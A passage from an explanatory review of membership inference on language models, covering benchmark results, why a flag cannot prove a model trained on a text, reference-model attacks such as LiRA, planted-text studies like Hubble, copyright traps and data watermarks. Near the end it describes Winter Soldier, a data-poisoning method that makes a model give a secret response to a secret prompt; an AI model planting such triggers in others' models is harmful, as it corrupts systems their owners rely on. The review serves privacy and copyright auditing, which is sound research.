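| CAMIA | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 11% |
| Guided Instruction | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 4% |

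On pretraining data, a flag from the zlib attack multiplies the odds of membership by 13/5, or 2.6. If one candidate in 500 is a member, only about 0.5% of the flagged texts will be members.

Training the attacks on labelled examples hardly helped. The supervised version of CAMIA also reached 0.68 when Shi and colleagues trained it on examples from the domain under test, but fell to 0.61 when they trained it on the other eight domains. A second supervised attack, MIA-Tuner, fell from 0.55 to 0.49 with the same change. The third, which fine-tunes the target model on known non-members and measures how the scores change, did worse on average than the simple scores it started from.

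### Where the signal is

Most of the success in the later stages comes from one kind of text. The next table breaks the results down by source, averaged over the eight attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60. It also shows how many times each member occurred in the training data.

| Stage | Text | AUC | Copies per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages | 0.62 | 9 |
| Pretraining | Academic papers | 0.50 | 1.1 |
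| Pretraining | Mathematical web pages | 0.57 | 1 |
| Pretraining | Code (Python; Java) | 0.59; 0.64 | 1; 1 |
| Mid-training | GSM8K problems | 0.88 | 6 |
| Mid-training | Stack Exchange (mathematics; programming) | 0.61; 0.61 | 6; 6 |
| Post-training | SFT examples (Aya; WildChat) | 0.59; 0.62 | 2.1; 2 |
| Post-training | DPO examples | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning problems (GSM8K; MATH) | 0.90; 0.74 | 1.3; 1.5 |

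GSM8K is a curated collection of school-level mathematics problems, and MATH is a curated collection of competition problems. The eight attacks averaged 0.86 on these two collections and 0.59 on everything else. Mathematical text from the web was no easier to detect than other web text. When Shi and colleagues leave out the curated problems, the gap between the most and least detectable training stages shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06, so mid-training itself does not seem to make text much more detectable.

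The reason the curated problems stand out is less clear. Shi and colleagues argue that repetition does not explain it, since the web pages had nine copies each and were harder to detect than the MATH problems, which had 1.5. But they did not count reworded versions. OLMo 2's training data included MetaMath and OpenMathInstruct 2, which contain many problems and solutions generated from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH. The same GSM8K questions also appear in mid-training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not train the model to predict the questions, so the high AUC for "post-training" mathematics may well come from earlier stages.

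The finding is still useful to anyone checking for benchmark contamination, because benchmark questions often look like these problems. It is much less useful to the owner of a news article or a novel, which is more like the web pages and papers. The finding also held for another model family, Olmo 3, on which the five best attacks had AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00 for the GSM8K problems.

Larger models were easier to attack, up to a point. The average AUC of the better unsupervised attacks rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, but only to 0.69 at 32 billion. Some of the rise may come from extra exposures to the mid-training mathematics data rather than from size. AI2 trained the smallest model on that data once. For the 13- and 32-billion models, it averaged the weights of four mid-training runs, three of which used the data twice and one four times. The average rose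 little after 13 billion partly because zlib already had an AUC of 0.99 on GSM8K at that size, which left almost no room for improvement.

To measure the effect of careless matching, Shi and colleagues also kept the non-members in seven of the domains and replaced the members with randomly chosen training texts. The AUC of every unsupervised attack they compared changed significantly in at least three domains, and the largest change was 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. On mathematical web pages, AUC rose by 0.29 for the average-loss attack and fell by 0.31 for the zlib attack. A badly matched benchmark can therefore hide a real signal or create a false one.

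Some attacks also depend on assumptions that fail for certain kinds of text. ReCaLL puts a known non-member in front of the text and measures how far the log-likelihood falls, assuming it falls further for members. On GSM8K its AUC was 0.10, far worse than guessing. The problems all follow one format, so the prefix acted as a worked example and made members easier to predict. Reversing the score would have given an AUC of 0.90, but an attacker without labelled examples couldn't know to reverse it.

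### Why a flag is not proof

Better attacks may come, but for Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, accuracy is not the main obstacle. An accuser has to show that the attack would rarely flag the text if the developer had not used it. In their formulation, the false-positive rate is

FPR = Pr[s(x; M) > τ], where M is a model trained on the same data without x

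An attack's false positive rate for a text x is the probability that it flags x when the model was trained without x, measured over repeated training runs. Estimating this rate requires training such models, which outsiders cannot do. Accusers instead use the one model they have and count how often the attack flags other texts that they know the developer did not use.

An attack's false-positive rate on a particular text x can be very different from its rate on other unused texts. Suppose that the model has a loss of 0 on x in half of all training runs without x and a loss of 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other unused text is always 1. An attack that flags losses below 0.5 has a false-positive rate of 50% on x, but an accuser who tests the other texts would estimate that rate at zero.

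This problem goes away if the owner randomly chooses which text from a pool to publish and the accuser uses the rest of the pool for comparison. An unlucky choice is then rare, and the estimate already allows for it. The result depends on the comparison texts being comparable, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with all the usual sources. Texts published after the model's training cutoff, as in WikiMIA, differ from earlier ones in subject and style. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have copied the site a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data. Comparing them also can't show whether older works were in the training data.

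An author can show that the developer never had her unpublished drafts, but they are still a flawed comparison for the published text. The final version is usually more polished, and publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about him. The accuser would mistake this for evidence that the developer had used the books.

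*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had earlier raised a related objection, also with court cases in mind. It found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. A developer could therefore argue to a judge that the attack identifies at best a group of similar texts, not the one at issue.

A low false-positive rate measured on Pythia or OLMo 2 applies only to those models and texts, and the large shifts in OLMo-Detect suggest that the rate could be quite different elsewhere. The argument that these attacks cannot prove a developer used a particular text seems right. The attacks can still be useful in research, where the same people control the data and know the answer, and an investigator can use a flag to decide where to look. But without a false-positive rate, nobody can say how much a flag should raise the probability that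 a developer used a particular book.

Retraining the model without the text would meet the objection, but a court that could order the developer to do this could instead order a search of the training data, at far lower cost. The text's owner can also meet the objection by adding a randomly chosen string or statistical watermark before publication. The alternatives not chosen then serve as the comparison.

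For a text that is already public, the remaining way to test whether a model was trained on it is to make the model reproduce it. If a short prompt yields a long and distinctive passage word for word, coincidence is very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, assuming that all continuations are about equally likely. A passage of 50 tokens with only two plausible choices at each position has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible versions, so even a million prompts would give a rate of about one in a billion. The passage has to be hard to guess, since any model will continue "1 2 3 4" correctly, and the prompt must not contain the answer. The model may have learned the passage from a quotation on another website, so the test shows that the words were in the training data but not where the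 developer got them. A failed attempt shows very little, because models can reproduce only a small part of what they were trained on.

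## Attacks that train many reference models

Single-model attacks may fail on pretraining text because they are crude, or because one text among billions leaves too little trace for any attack to find. To tell which, researchers can run the strongest attack available, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced and tested mostly on image classifiers. The attacker must train dozens or hundreds of models in the same way as the target. This is easy when each model trains in six minutes, as their smaller classifiers did. For large models, it still takes too much compute, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026). Earlier studies of language models therefore used weaker attacks, or strong attacks on fewer than 100,000 texts.

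### How LiRA works

With LiRA, the attacker finds out what log-likelihood to expect for the particular text x, both from models that trained on it and from models that did not:

1. Collect a pool of texts like the target's training data, including x. Train many reference models on random halves of the pool, using the target's architecture and settings. About half of them will have trained on x.
2. Compute L(x; R), the log-likelihood per token, for every reference model R.
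3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on x, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the rest, with μ_out and σ_out.
4. Compute L(x; M) for the target M, and divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second:

Λ(x) = p(L(x; M) | μ_in, σ_in) / p(L(x; M) | μ_out, σ_out)

The attacker flags x as a member if Λ(x) exceeds a threshold. Suppose the reference models trained with x average −2.9 and those trained without it average −3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's value is −2.8, it is one standard deviation above the first mean and two above the second, and Λ is about 4.5. The same reference models work for every text in the pool, because each text is in about half of the training sets.

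The attack uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, no test detects more members at a given false-positive rate than one that sets a threshold on this ratio. The guarantee covers only the information that goes into the ratio. Carlini and colleagues would ideally have compared the probabilities of the whole trained model, but nobody can calculate those, so they used only the model's loss on x. Because they assumed normal distributions, they had only four quantities to estimate and needed 400 times fewer models to match an earlier attack that didn't make this assumption.

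When the two standard deviations are equal, the logarithm of the ratio is

log Λ(x) = [(μ_in − μ_out) / σ²] × [L(x; M) − (μ_in + μ_out)/2]

The difference μ_in − μ_out is the counterfactual memorization of x. A text is therefore easy to detect when training on it changes the log-likelihood by much more than σ, the ordinary variation between training runs.

### Cheaper versions

The attack above is the "online" version. An attacker who receives a new text has to train new models on it. In the "offline" version, the attacker trains reference models in advance, all without x, and computes

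s(x) = Pr[Z < L(x; M)], where Z is normal with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out

In the example, s(x) is 0.977, so about 2.3% of models trained without x would assign it a log-likelihood at least as high as the target's. That 2.3% is an estimate of the false-positive rate for x itself. Someone who can imitate the developer's training can compute this estimate, although Zhang and colleagues had argued that an accuser needs it and cannot get it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues found that the offline version identified at most a fifth fewer members than the online one.

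With a single reference model R there is no spread to estimate, and the attacker can only subtract:

s(x) = L(x; M) − L(x; R)

The gap is the difference between the two models' average log-probabilities per token, so multiplying it by the number of tokens gives log(p_M(x)/p_R(x)), where p_M(x) and p_R(x) are the probabilities that the models give to the whole text. This reference ratio treats a gap of 0.2 the same way for every text, even though some texts vary more than others between models that weren't trained on them. If the standard deviation among models trained without x is 0.05, a gap of 0.2 is four standard deviations and strong evidence that M was trained on x. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the same gap is only one standard deviation and weak evidence.

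Most of LiRA's advantage over the average-loss attack can come from subtracting the reference models' average loss. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model for 20 passes over half of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the average-loss attack detected 0.1% of members, no better than chance. Subtracting the average loss of the reference models that had not trained on the text raised this to 1.1%, and LiRA reached 1.4%.

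### What an AUC of 0.76 can mean

Suppose that an attack's scores are normally distributed for both members and non-members, with the same standard deviation, and that the two means are one standard deviation apart. The difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's score then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

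AUC = Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. To wrongly flag only 1% of non-members, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. That is 1.33 above the members' mean, and 1 − Φ(1.33) is about 0.09. An attack that ranks a random pair correctly three times in four catches only 9% of members at this threshold.

Other attacks with the same AUC would catch far more members, or far fewer:

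| Attack | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes 52% of members with certainty and guesses about all other texts | 0.76 | 52% |
| Normally distributed scores, one standard deviation apart | 0.76 | 9% |
| Recognizes 52% of non-members with certainty and guesses about all other texts | 0.76 | 2% |

### Four thousand training runs

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on pretrained language models at a much larger scale than anyone before. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of filtered web pages. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of up to about 100 million texts, which averaged about 400 tokens. Most of the attacks used 128 reference models, about 64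 of which had trained on any given text.

Training the 128 reference models, each with 1 billion parameters and 20.4 billion tokens, takes about 1.6 × 10²² operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 11,000 hours on an H100, or $22,000 at $2 an hour. It is somewhat less compute than a single compute-optimal run at 13 billion parameters.

Under compute-optimal training, with one pass over the data, LiRA beat chance at every size but never reached an AUC of 0.7:

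| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

So the earlier attacks were missing a real but weak signal. The single-model attacks did no better than chance in Wang and colleagues' checkpoint test, though that test used different models and texts.

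The table is not good evidence of a trend with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected a roughly flat line, because the data grew in proportion to the model, and they offer only tentative reasons for the drop at 489 million parameters. Training details can matter as much as size. In another experiment, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 instead of 0.678 after one pass over the same amount of data. The researchers attribute the gap to different learning rates and chance variation between runs.

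More reference models helped, with diminishing returns. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from about 0.56 with one reference model trained on the text and one not, to 0.63 with eight of each and 0.68 with 64 of each. Going from 128 of each to 256 improved it by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have changed the results. An attacker with less computing power may do better with RMIA, a later attack that compares the text's score, relative to the reference models, with the scores of many other texts. With four reference models of each kind, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594, but with 64 of each, LiRA had the higher AUC, 0.678 to 0.658.

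### When the attack gets stronger

Repetition had by far the largest effect:

| Model and training data | Passes over the data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters, full dataset | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million parameters, half the dataset | 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million parameters, about 7 million texts | 1 | 0.573 |
| The same | 10 | 0.797 |
| 140 million parameters, about 500,000 texts | 1 | 0.604 |
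| The same | 2 | 0.864 |
| The same | 3 | 0.944 |
| The same | 13 or more | Close to 1 |

The first two rows use the same total number of training tokens, so the increase comes from seeing half as many texts twice. On the 44-million model, the attack's AUC rose from 0.628 after the first pass to 0.744 after the second, but the attack did slightly worse at very low false-positive rates, where an attacker would most want a gain.

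Removing near-duplicates from C4 made almost no difference (0.683 before and 0.680 after). This is weak evidence about duplication, since the procedure removed only about 4% of the texts.

Hayes and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for the 140-million-parameter model, making one pass over the data each time. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 at both extremes, 50,000 and 10 million. With more data, each text has less influence on the finished model. The smallest runs may have scored low because they ended before the model had learned much. At the default batch size, 50,000 texts last about 390 steps, but the default schedule takes 750 steps to raise the learning rate to its peak.

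When the data was instead held fixed at about 8.3 million texts, detection rates rose steadily with model size, so a larger model is easier to attack if the data does not grow with it.

Detection rates as well as AUCs are available for two models trained on about 500,000 texts, far less than the compute-optimal amount. The 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.706 and a detection rate of 10.4% at 1% false positives. The 302-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.752 and a detection rate of 18.1%. If the scores of members and non-members followed normal distributions with equal variance, those AUCs would give detection rates of about 6% and 9%. The attack does better at this threshold, probably because the models memorize some texts much more strongly than average. Even so, if one candidate in 500 were a member, only about 3.5% of the texts flagged for the larger model would be members.

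### Retraining the target

Hayes and colleagues tested whether retraining a model changes the attack's verdict on a single text. They trained the 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the texts, and attacked every copy with the same 128 reference models. Verdicts on individual texts changed a great deal between copies, even though the AUC had a standard deviation of only 0.007.

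They measure this with the flip rate, the chance that two of the retrained models give different verdicts on a text. If the attack flags the text in a fraction θ of the runs, then

flip rate = 2θ(1 − θ)

which is 0 when the verdict is always the same and 0.5 when the attack flags the text half the time. They call a verdict indistinguishable from a coin flip if the attack flagged the text in 52 to 75 of the 127 runs. At a false-positive rate of 2%, this was true of 18% of members and 0.03% of non-members. For about 40% of members the flip rate was at least 0.4, meaning that the attack flagged them in roughly 28% to 72% of the runs.

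At a 1% false positive rate, 34% of the attack's correct flags were on texts with coin-flip verdicts, and 68% were on texts with a flip rate of at least 0.4. At a stricter 0.1% false positive rate, the shares were lower but still 15% and 42%. Hayes and colleagues looked for a clear example of a member that the attack flagged consistently in the 302-million-parameter model but found none.

They conclude that a correct flag on such a text is about as informative as a coin toss, which seems too strong. If the attack flags a text in half of the runs that include it and 1% of the runs that do not, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 50, while a failure to flag it only about halves them. The flip rate cannot measure how often the attack would flag a member in runs without it, because all 127 models trained on the same members. It does show that the attack often misses these texts, and that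 another team repeating the training could easily get the opposite result.

Some of the instability probably reflects real differences between the models. A new seed changes when each text appears in training, and a model may retain a text from the last few thousand steps but not one from the beginning.

### Which texts are most exposed

For the compute-optimal 140-million-parameter model, the average chance of correctly identifying a member was close to 50% for most of the training run and rose only for texts that appeared near the end. Longer texts were easier to identify as members, as were texts with distinctive vocabulary or with characters that the model's tokenizer had no token for.

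Even the most confident predictions about this model were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members, compared with the 500 expected by chance, so a top score multiplied the odds of membership by only 2.5. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found a similar weakness in image classifiers. LiRA's scores ranked examples usefully overall, but the examples at the very top changed from run to run. The paper therefore recommends using the attack to rank examples in an audit, not to identify a few members with certainty.

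Hayes and colleagues then checked whether the model could reproduce the same 1,000 texts. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability, about 0.7%, was for a member. For most texts, both members and non-members, the probability was below 10⁻⁴³. The model was no more likely to reproduce texts with high membership scores than other texts.

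Membership inference depends on how much training on a text raised its probability, whereas extraction depends on how high that probability is after training. If training raises the log-likelihood of a 50-token passage by 0.1 per token, the passage becomes about 150 times more probable, but if its probability started at 10⁻⁶⁰, the model will still never generate it. A low membership risk also doesn't rule out extraction, so researchers have to test for each separately.

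### Larger models and other attacks

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. That claim is reasonable for attacks that use only the model's loss on a text. It is less well supported for an attacker who has the weights, because LiRA does not use anything inside the model, and the optimality theorem does not cover information the attack leaves out.

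The experiments also don't show how easy it is to detect training texts in commercial models, which are far larger and train for far longer. In the experiments, more parameters made texts easier to detect, but beyond about a million texts, more data made them harder to detect. In practice, data has often grown faster than parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model trained on about 2,700 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the compute-optimal runs, which would suggest a weaker signal for a text that appeared once and early. Texts that a developer repeats, or saves for the last stage of training, could be much easier to detect. Testing this directly on Olmo 3 Think with 128 reference models would cost around $350 million, at about $2.75 million a run.

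## Text planted on purpose to measure memorization or prove use

LiRA needs many reference models to estimate how predictable a text is to a model that hasn't trained on it. Anyone who can prepare the text before training can use a method that takes less compute. They create a pool of similar texts, plant a random selection in the training data, and hold back the rest. Because the selection is random, if the model's scores for the two groups differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be training. Researchers use planted text to measure memorization, and owners of books and websites can use it to test whether a developer trained on their work.

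### A test with one random string

Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of characters, draws one by lot, and adds it to a few hundred articles before publication. It keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the newspaper computes the log-likelihood per token of all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the model did not train on the articles, nothing distinguishes the published string from the others, and it has a probability of 1 in 1,000 of ranking first. In general, if k of the m unused strings score at least as high as the published one, the probability of ranking that high without training is

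p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

so third place would give 0.003. The result holds for any model and any training data, because the randomness comes from the newspaper's own draw. This is the valid false-positive rate that accusers lack when they compare a text with other people's writing.

If the string would rank first in half of the models trained on the articles, a first-place rank multiplies the odds that a model trained on them by 0.5/0.001, or 500. Someone who had put the chance at one in 500 would now put it at about even. The newspaper would still have to convince a court that it drew the string at random before publication, perhaps by depositing the full list with a third party. It would also have to report how many models it tested, since testing 100 unrelated models gives a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. As with a reproduced passage, the result would not show where the developer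 got the text.

### The Hubble models

*Hubble* uses the same method to measure memorization in language models. Its eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of filtered web text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions. The standard version trained on the web text alone, while the perturbed version trained on the same text in nearly the same order, plus planted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions.

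The researchers randomly assigned most of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep the counts accurate, they removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted texts. They then inserted each text whole between two ordinary documents, with at most one per training sequence. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

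Because one run contained so many experiments, the researchers trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one set of planted texts (copyright, privacy or benchmark). These behaved like the main model on the same texts, so the experiments had not noticeably affected one another. There was a problem with one dataset, a small language test called ELLie. Many of its questions share their first sentence, but the researchers had assigned each question to a group separately, so a question planted zero times could have a near-copy planted 16 times. The perturbed models answered more than half of the supposedly unseen questions correctly, while the standard models answered almost none. Overlapping texts have to go into the same group for the held-back texts to be a fair comparison.

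The table gives the AUC of the average-loss attack on the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The non-members always come from the same pool as the members, but the researchers held them back from training. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | MMLU, 1B | MMLU, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
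| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The attacks that do little better than guessing on ordinary pretraining text work almost perfectly on text repeated often enough in the training data. The larger model needed about a quarter as many copies as the smaller one to reach a similar AUC.

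The standard models provide a check on the first row. Their training data included none of the planted texts, so every attack on them should have an AUC of 0.5. The average-loss attack scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on the standard 8-billion model, with the largest errors for the most repeated texts, which were also the fewest. For book passages with one copy, it scored 0.54 on the perturbed model and 0.52 on the standard one, a difference too small to mean much. Min-K%++ provides better evidence. Its AUC for MMLU questions with one copy was 0.58 on the perturbed model and 0.51 on the standard one, and for biographies it was 0.57 and 0.50. A single exposure probably left a weak trace in these cases.

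Min-K%++ was also ahead at 16 copies (0.94 for MMLU on the larger model, against 0.86 for average loss), although it had been one of the weaker attacks on OLMo-Detect. All four attacks in the study used only the target model. The standard model differs little from the perturbed one except for the planted texts, so it would make an unusually good reference model, and an attacker with access to it could probably get higher scores.

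### Dilution and timing

On nearly every test, memorization in the 8-billion-parameter model rose more slowly with repetition when the model trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. *Hubble* calls this dilution. A text with 64 copies appears about once every 1.6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 7.8 billion in the larger, so the model trained on the larger corpus has more time to forget the text between exposures.

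The researchers conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. The direction of the effect is clear, but two corpus sizes are too few to tell whether five times as many copies would exactly offset five times as much data. The researchers recommend that developers protect sensitive data by diluting it in a larger corpus. Dilution also means that data owners need to plant more copies of a text to detect it in the trained model.

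The researchers tested timing with six more models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, by planting the texts in only one half or one quarter of the run. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter showed no memorization on their tests at the end of the run, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter had memorized more than the model that had the same texts throughout. Density may explain part of the higher memorization, because fitting the copies into a quarter of the run makes them four times as dense. But the copies were equally dense in the first and last quarters, so the difference between those two models comes from timing. In checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies kept coming, peaked once they stopped, and then declined.

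*Position* (2026) recounts that early experiments on Pythia suggested the order of training data makes no difference to memorization, but later work with better methods found that it does. The paper on the timing runs advises developers to put sensitive data early in training. This helps only with texts a developer has already identified as sensitive, and the developer could leave many of those out. The tests also set only a lower limit on what a model retains, so a more sensitive attack might still find a trace of the early texts.

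### Recognizing a text and reproducing it

The researchers also tested extraction by giving each model the first 50 tokens of a planted passage and checking whether it continued with the next part word for word. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies were enough to raise the log-likelihood significantly, but verbatim continuation became more common only at 16 copies. *Position* cites these models as further evidence that verbatim memorization takes substantial repetition.

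How much a model reveals also depends on the prompt. The invented biographies gave each person a birthplace, a university, an email address and a long random identifier, among other details. When an attacker had all but one detail of a biography that appeared 16 times in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus almost always supplied the missing one. Attackers with only the name succeeded much less often. The models could complete the identifier when the prompt included all the biography's text before it, but not from the name alone. Even the standard models sometimes gave the right nationality, because names are a clue to it. Without those models for comparison, a researcher could have mistaken such guesses for leaks.

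When every copy of a biography was worded differently, an attacker who knew all the other details could still pick out the missing one 89% of the time, compared with 100% for exact copies. Attacks using only the name worked better on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded copies than on the one trained on exact copies. Removing exact duplicates may therefore not protect a person whose details appear on many differently worded pages. For MMLU, however, models trained on reworded questions did no better than guessing on the originals.

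### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch copyists. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to books. They planted an artificial passage in each of 7,500 public-domain books and included the books in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Membership attacks on unaltered books barely worked on this model, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52.

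Another language model generated the traps, and the researchers held back a second set made the same way. The AUCs below are for an attack that divides the target model's loss on a trap by a reference model's loss on the same trap. The target model trained on each book twice, so it saw each trap twice as often as the column headings indicate.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
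|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

These numbers are discouraging for a single author. The books averaged 98,000 tokens, so 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would double the length of a typical one. The numbers also look low compared with *Hubble*, in which the 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.73 with 64 copies of a book passage, although it was trained on a sixth as much text. A likely reason is that all the copies of a trap were in the same book. Each 2,048-token training sequence would have contained about ten of them, and the model could predict the later ones by copying the first instead of memorizing it. The same number of copies spread over many documents should be easier to detect.

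A publisher can also combine results from many books. For each book, it can calculate the share of unused traps that score below the planted one. If the model wasn't trained on the book, this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If it was, the mean equals the AUC. At an AUC of 0.75, 13 books would typically give an average so high that, without training, one at least that high would occur only about 1 time in 1,000. At an AUC of 0.55, reaching that level would take more than 300 books.

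Less predictable traps worked better. With 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to 0.8 for the least. In natural web text, frequently repeated passages tend to be easy to predict, so studies that compare them with rarer passages mix the effect of repetition with that of predictability. Random planting avoids this problem.

### Data watermarks

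Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) proposed the test with one random string in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. They argue that such a test cannot use copyright traps, because the traps are not random. That seems too strict, since an owner could generate a thousand traps, publish one chosen at random and rank it against the rest.

The published string often scored better than every unused string they tried, which means that the rank alone could not distinguish a strong watermark from a very strong one. Wei and colleagues therefore also report

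Z = (T − μ) / s

where T is the model's average loss per token on the published string, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of its average loss on the unused strings. A large negative Z is strong evidence of training. Adding the string to more documents lowers T, but a loss cannot fall below zero, and in small models trained on 100 million tokens there was little to gain beyond 200 documents. Lengthening the string reduces s instead. An average over n roughly independent tokens has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n, so a string four times as long should halve s and double Z.

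They also tested whether the method would still work when the watermark was diluted in a larger corpus. They placed an 80-character string in 256 documents and used up to 12 billion tokens of training text. As the corpus grew, the loss on the string rose in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly changed in one with 410 million. When they enlarged the model and the corpus together, by up to six times, the watermark remained strong.

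Wei and colleagues tested a large model, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, using strings that were already in its training data. The strings were hashes, long, random-looking sequences of digits and letters that programs compute from files and that programmers often post. The researchers compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same form. Some 128-character hashes stood out by ten standard deviations after 12 occurrences, while shorter ones needed more than 100. Two long hashes that occurred many times gave weak results, and both were repeated within a single document, as the copyright traps were.

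They estimate that detection becomes reliable at about 90 occurrences, using a threshold of Z = −2. That threshold allows a false-positive rate of up to 5%, which is far looser than 1 in 1,000. Recent models also train on more than ten times as many tokens as BLOOM, which trained on about 366 billion. The number of copies an owner would need today is therefore uncertain, but even several hundred would be feasible for a news site with thousands of articles.

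### A mark that is absent from the training data

A developer could hide a memorized watermark by blocking any output that matches the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) get around such a filter with a form of data poisoning. The data owner makes a secret prompt and response from random tokens and publishes neither. The owner then uses their own model to compute how training on the secret pair would change its weights, and searches for other texts that would change them in a similar direction. A model trained on those texts becomes more likely to give the secret response to the secret prompt, even though neither appears in its training data.

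Here too the false-positive rate follows from the random draw. If the model's vocabulary has V tokens and the owner looks at its ℓ most probable next tokens, a randomly drawn token is among them with probability ℓ/V. For n secret tokens, the number of matches in a model that did not train on the data has a binomial distribution:

Pr(j matches) = C(n, j) × (ℓ/V)ʲ × (1 − ℓ/V)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n tokens. The models in the study had 49,136 possible tokens. With ℓ = 20 and 20 secret tokens, even three matches would have a probability of about 1 in 13 million. The owner needs only a list of the most probable tokens, which some commercial interfaces provide, and not the probabilities of arbitrary text.

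Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% came from the crafted texts. For the largest model, the probability of getting the observed matches without training on those texts was about 10⁻⁵⁵, and benchmark scores did not drop. Min-K%, applied to 1,000 ordinary training samples from the same dataset, gave a probability of 0.025.

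The method is hard to use in practice. The owner has to train a model first and needs the same tokenizer as the developer. The study did not test whether the mark survives post-training. The crafted texts also look like scrambled language, and an ordinary quality filter rejected every one of them. The very small p-value therefore applies only if the developer does not use such a filter.

### What a developer can remove

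Most planted text relies on repetition, which deduplication is designed to remove. Meeus and colleagues expect their traps to survive the usual kind of deduplication, which compares whole documents, because each book containing a trap is different. Deduplicating passages within documents would remove the traps, but it takes more computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, to avoid accidental removal, but notes that a determined developer could still find them.

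Planted text can also put off readers, and few authors would accept a strange sentence repeated throughout a novel. Websites can include text that crawlers collect but visitors don't see, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a standard crawler picked up such a trap. Wei and colleagues replaced letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. A developer can undo this by converting the characters back, and the watermarks weakened one another when several owners used the method. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces some words with rarer synonyms, which improved detection on Pythia models given further training on the altered text.

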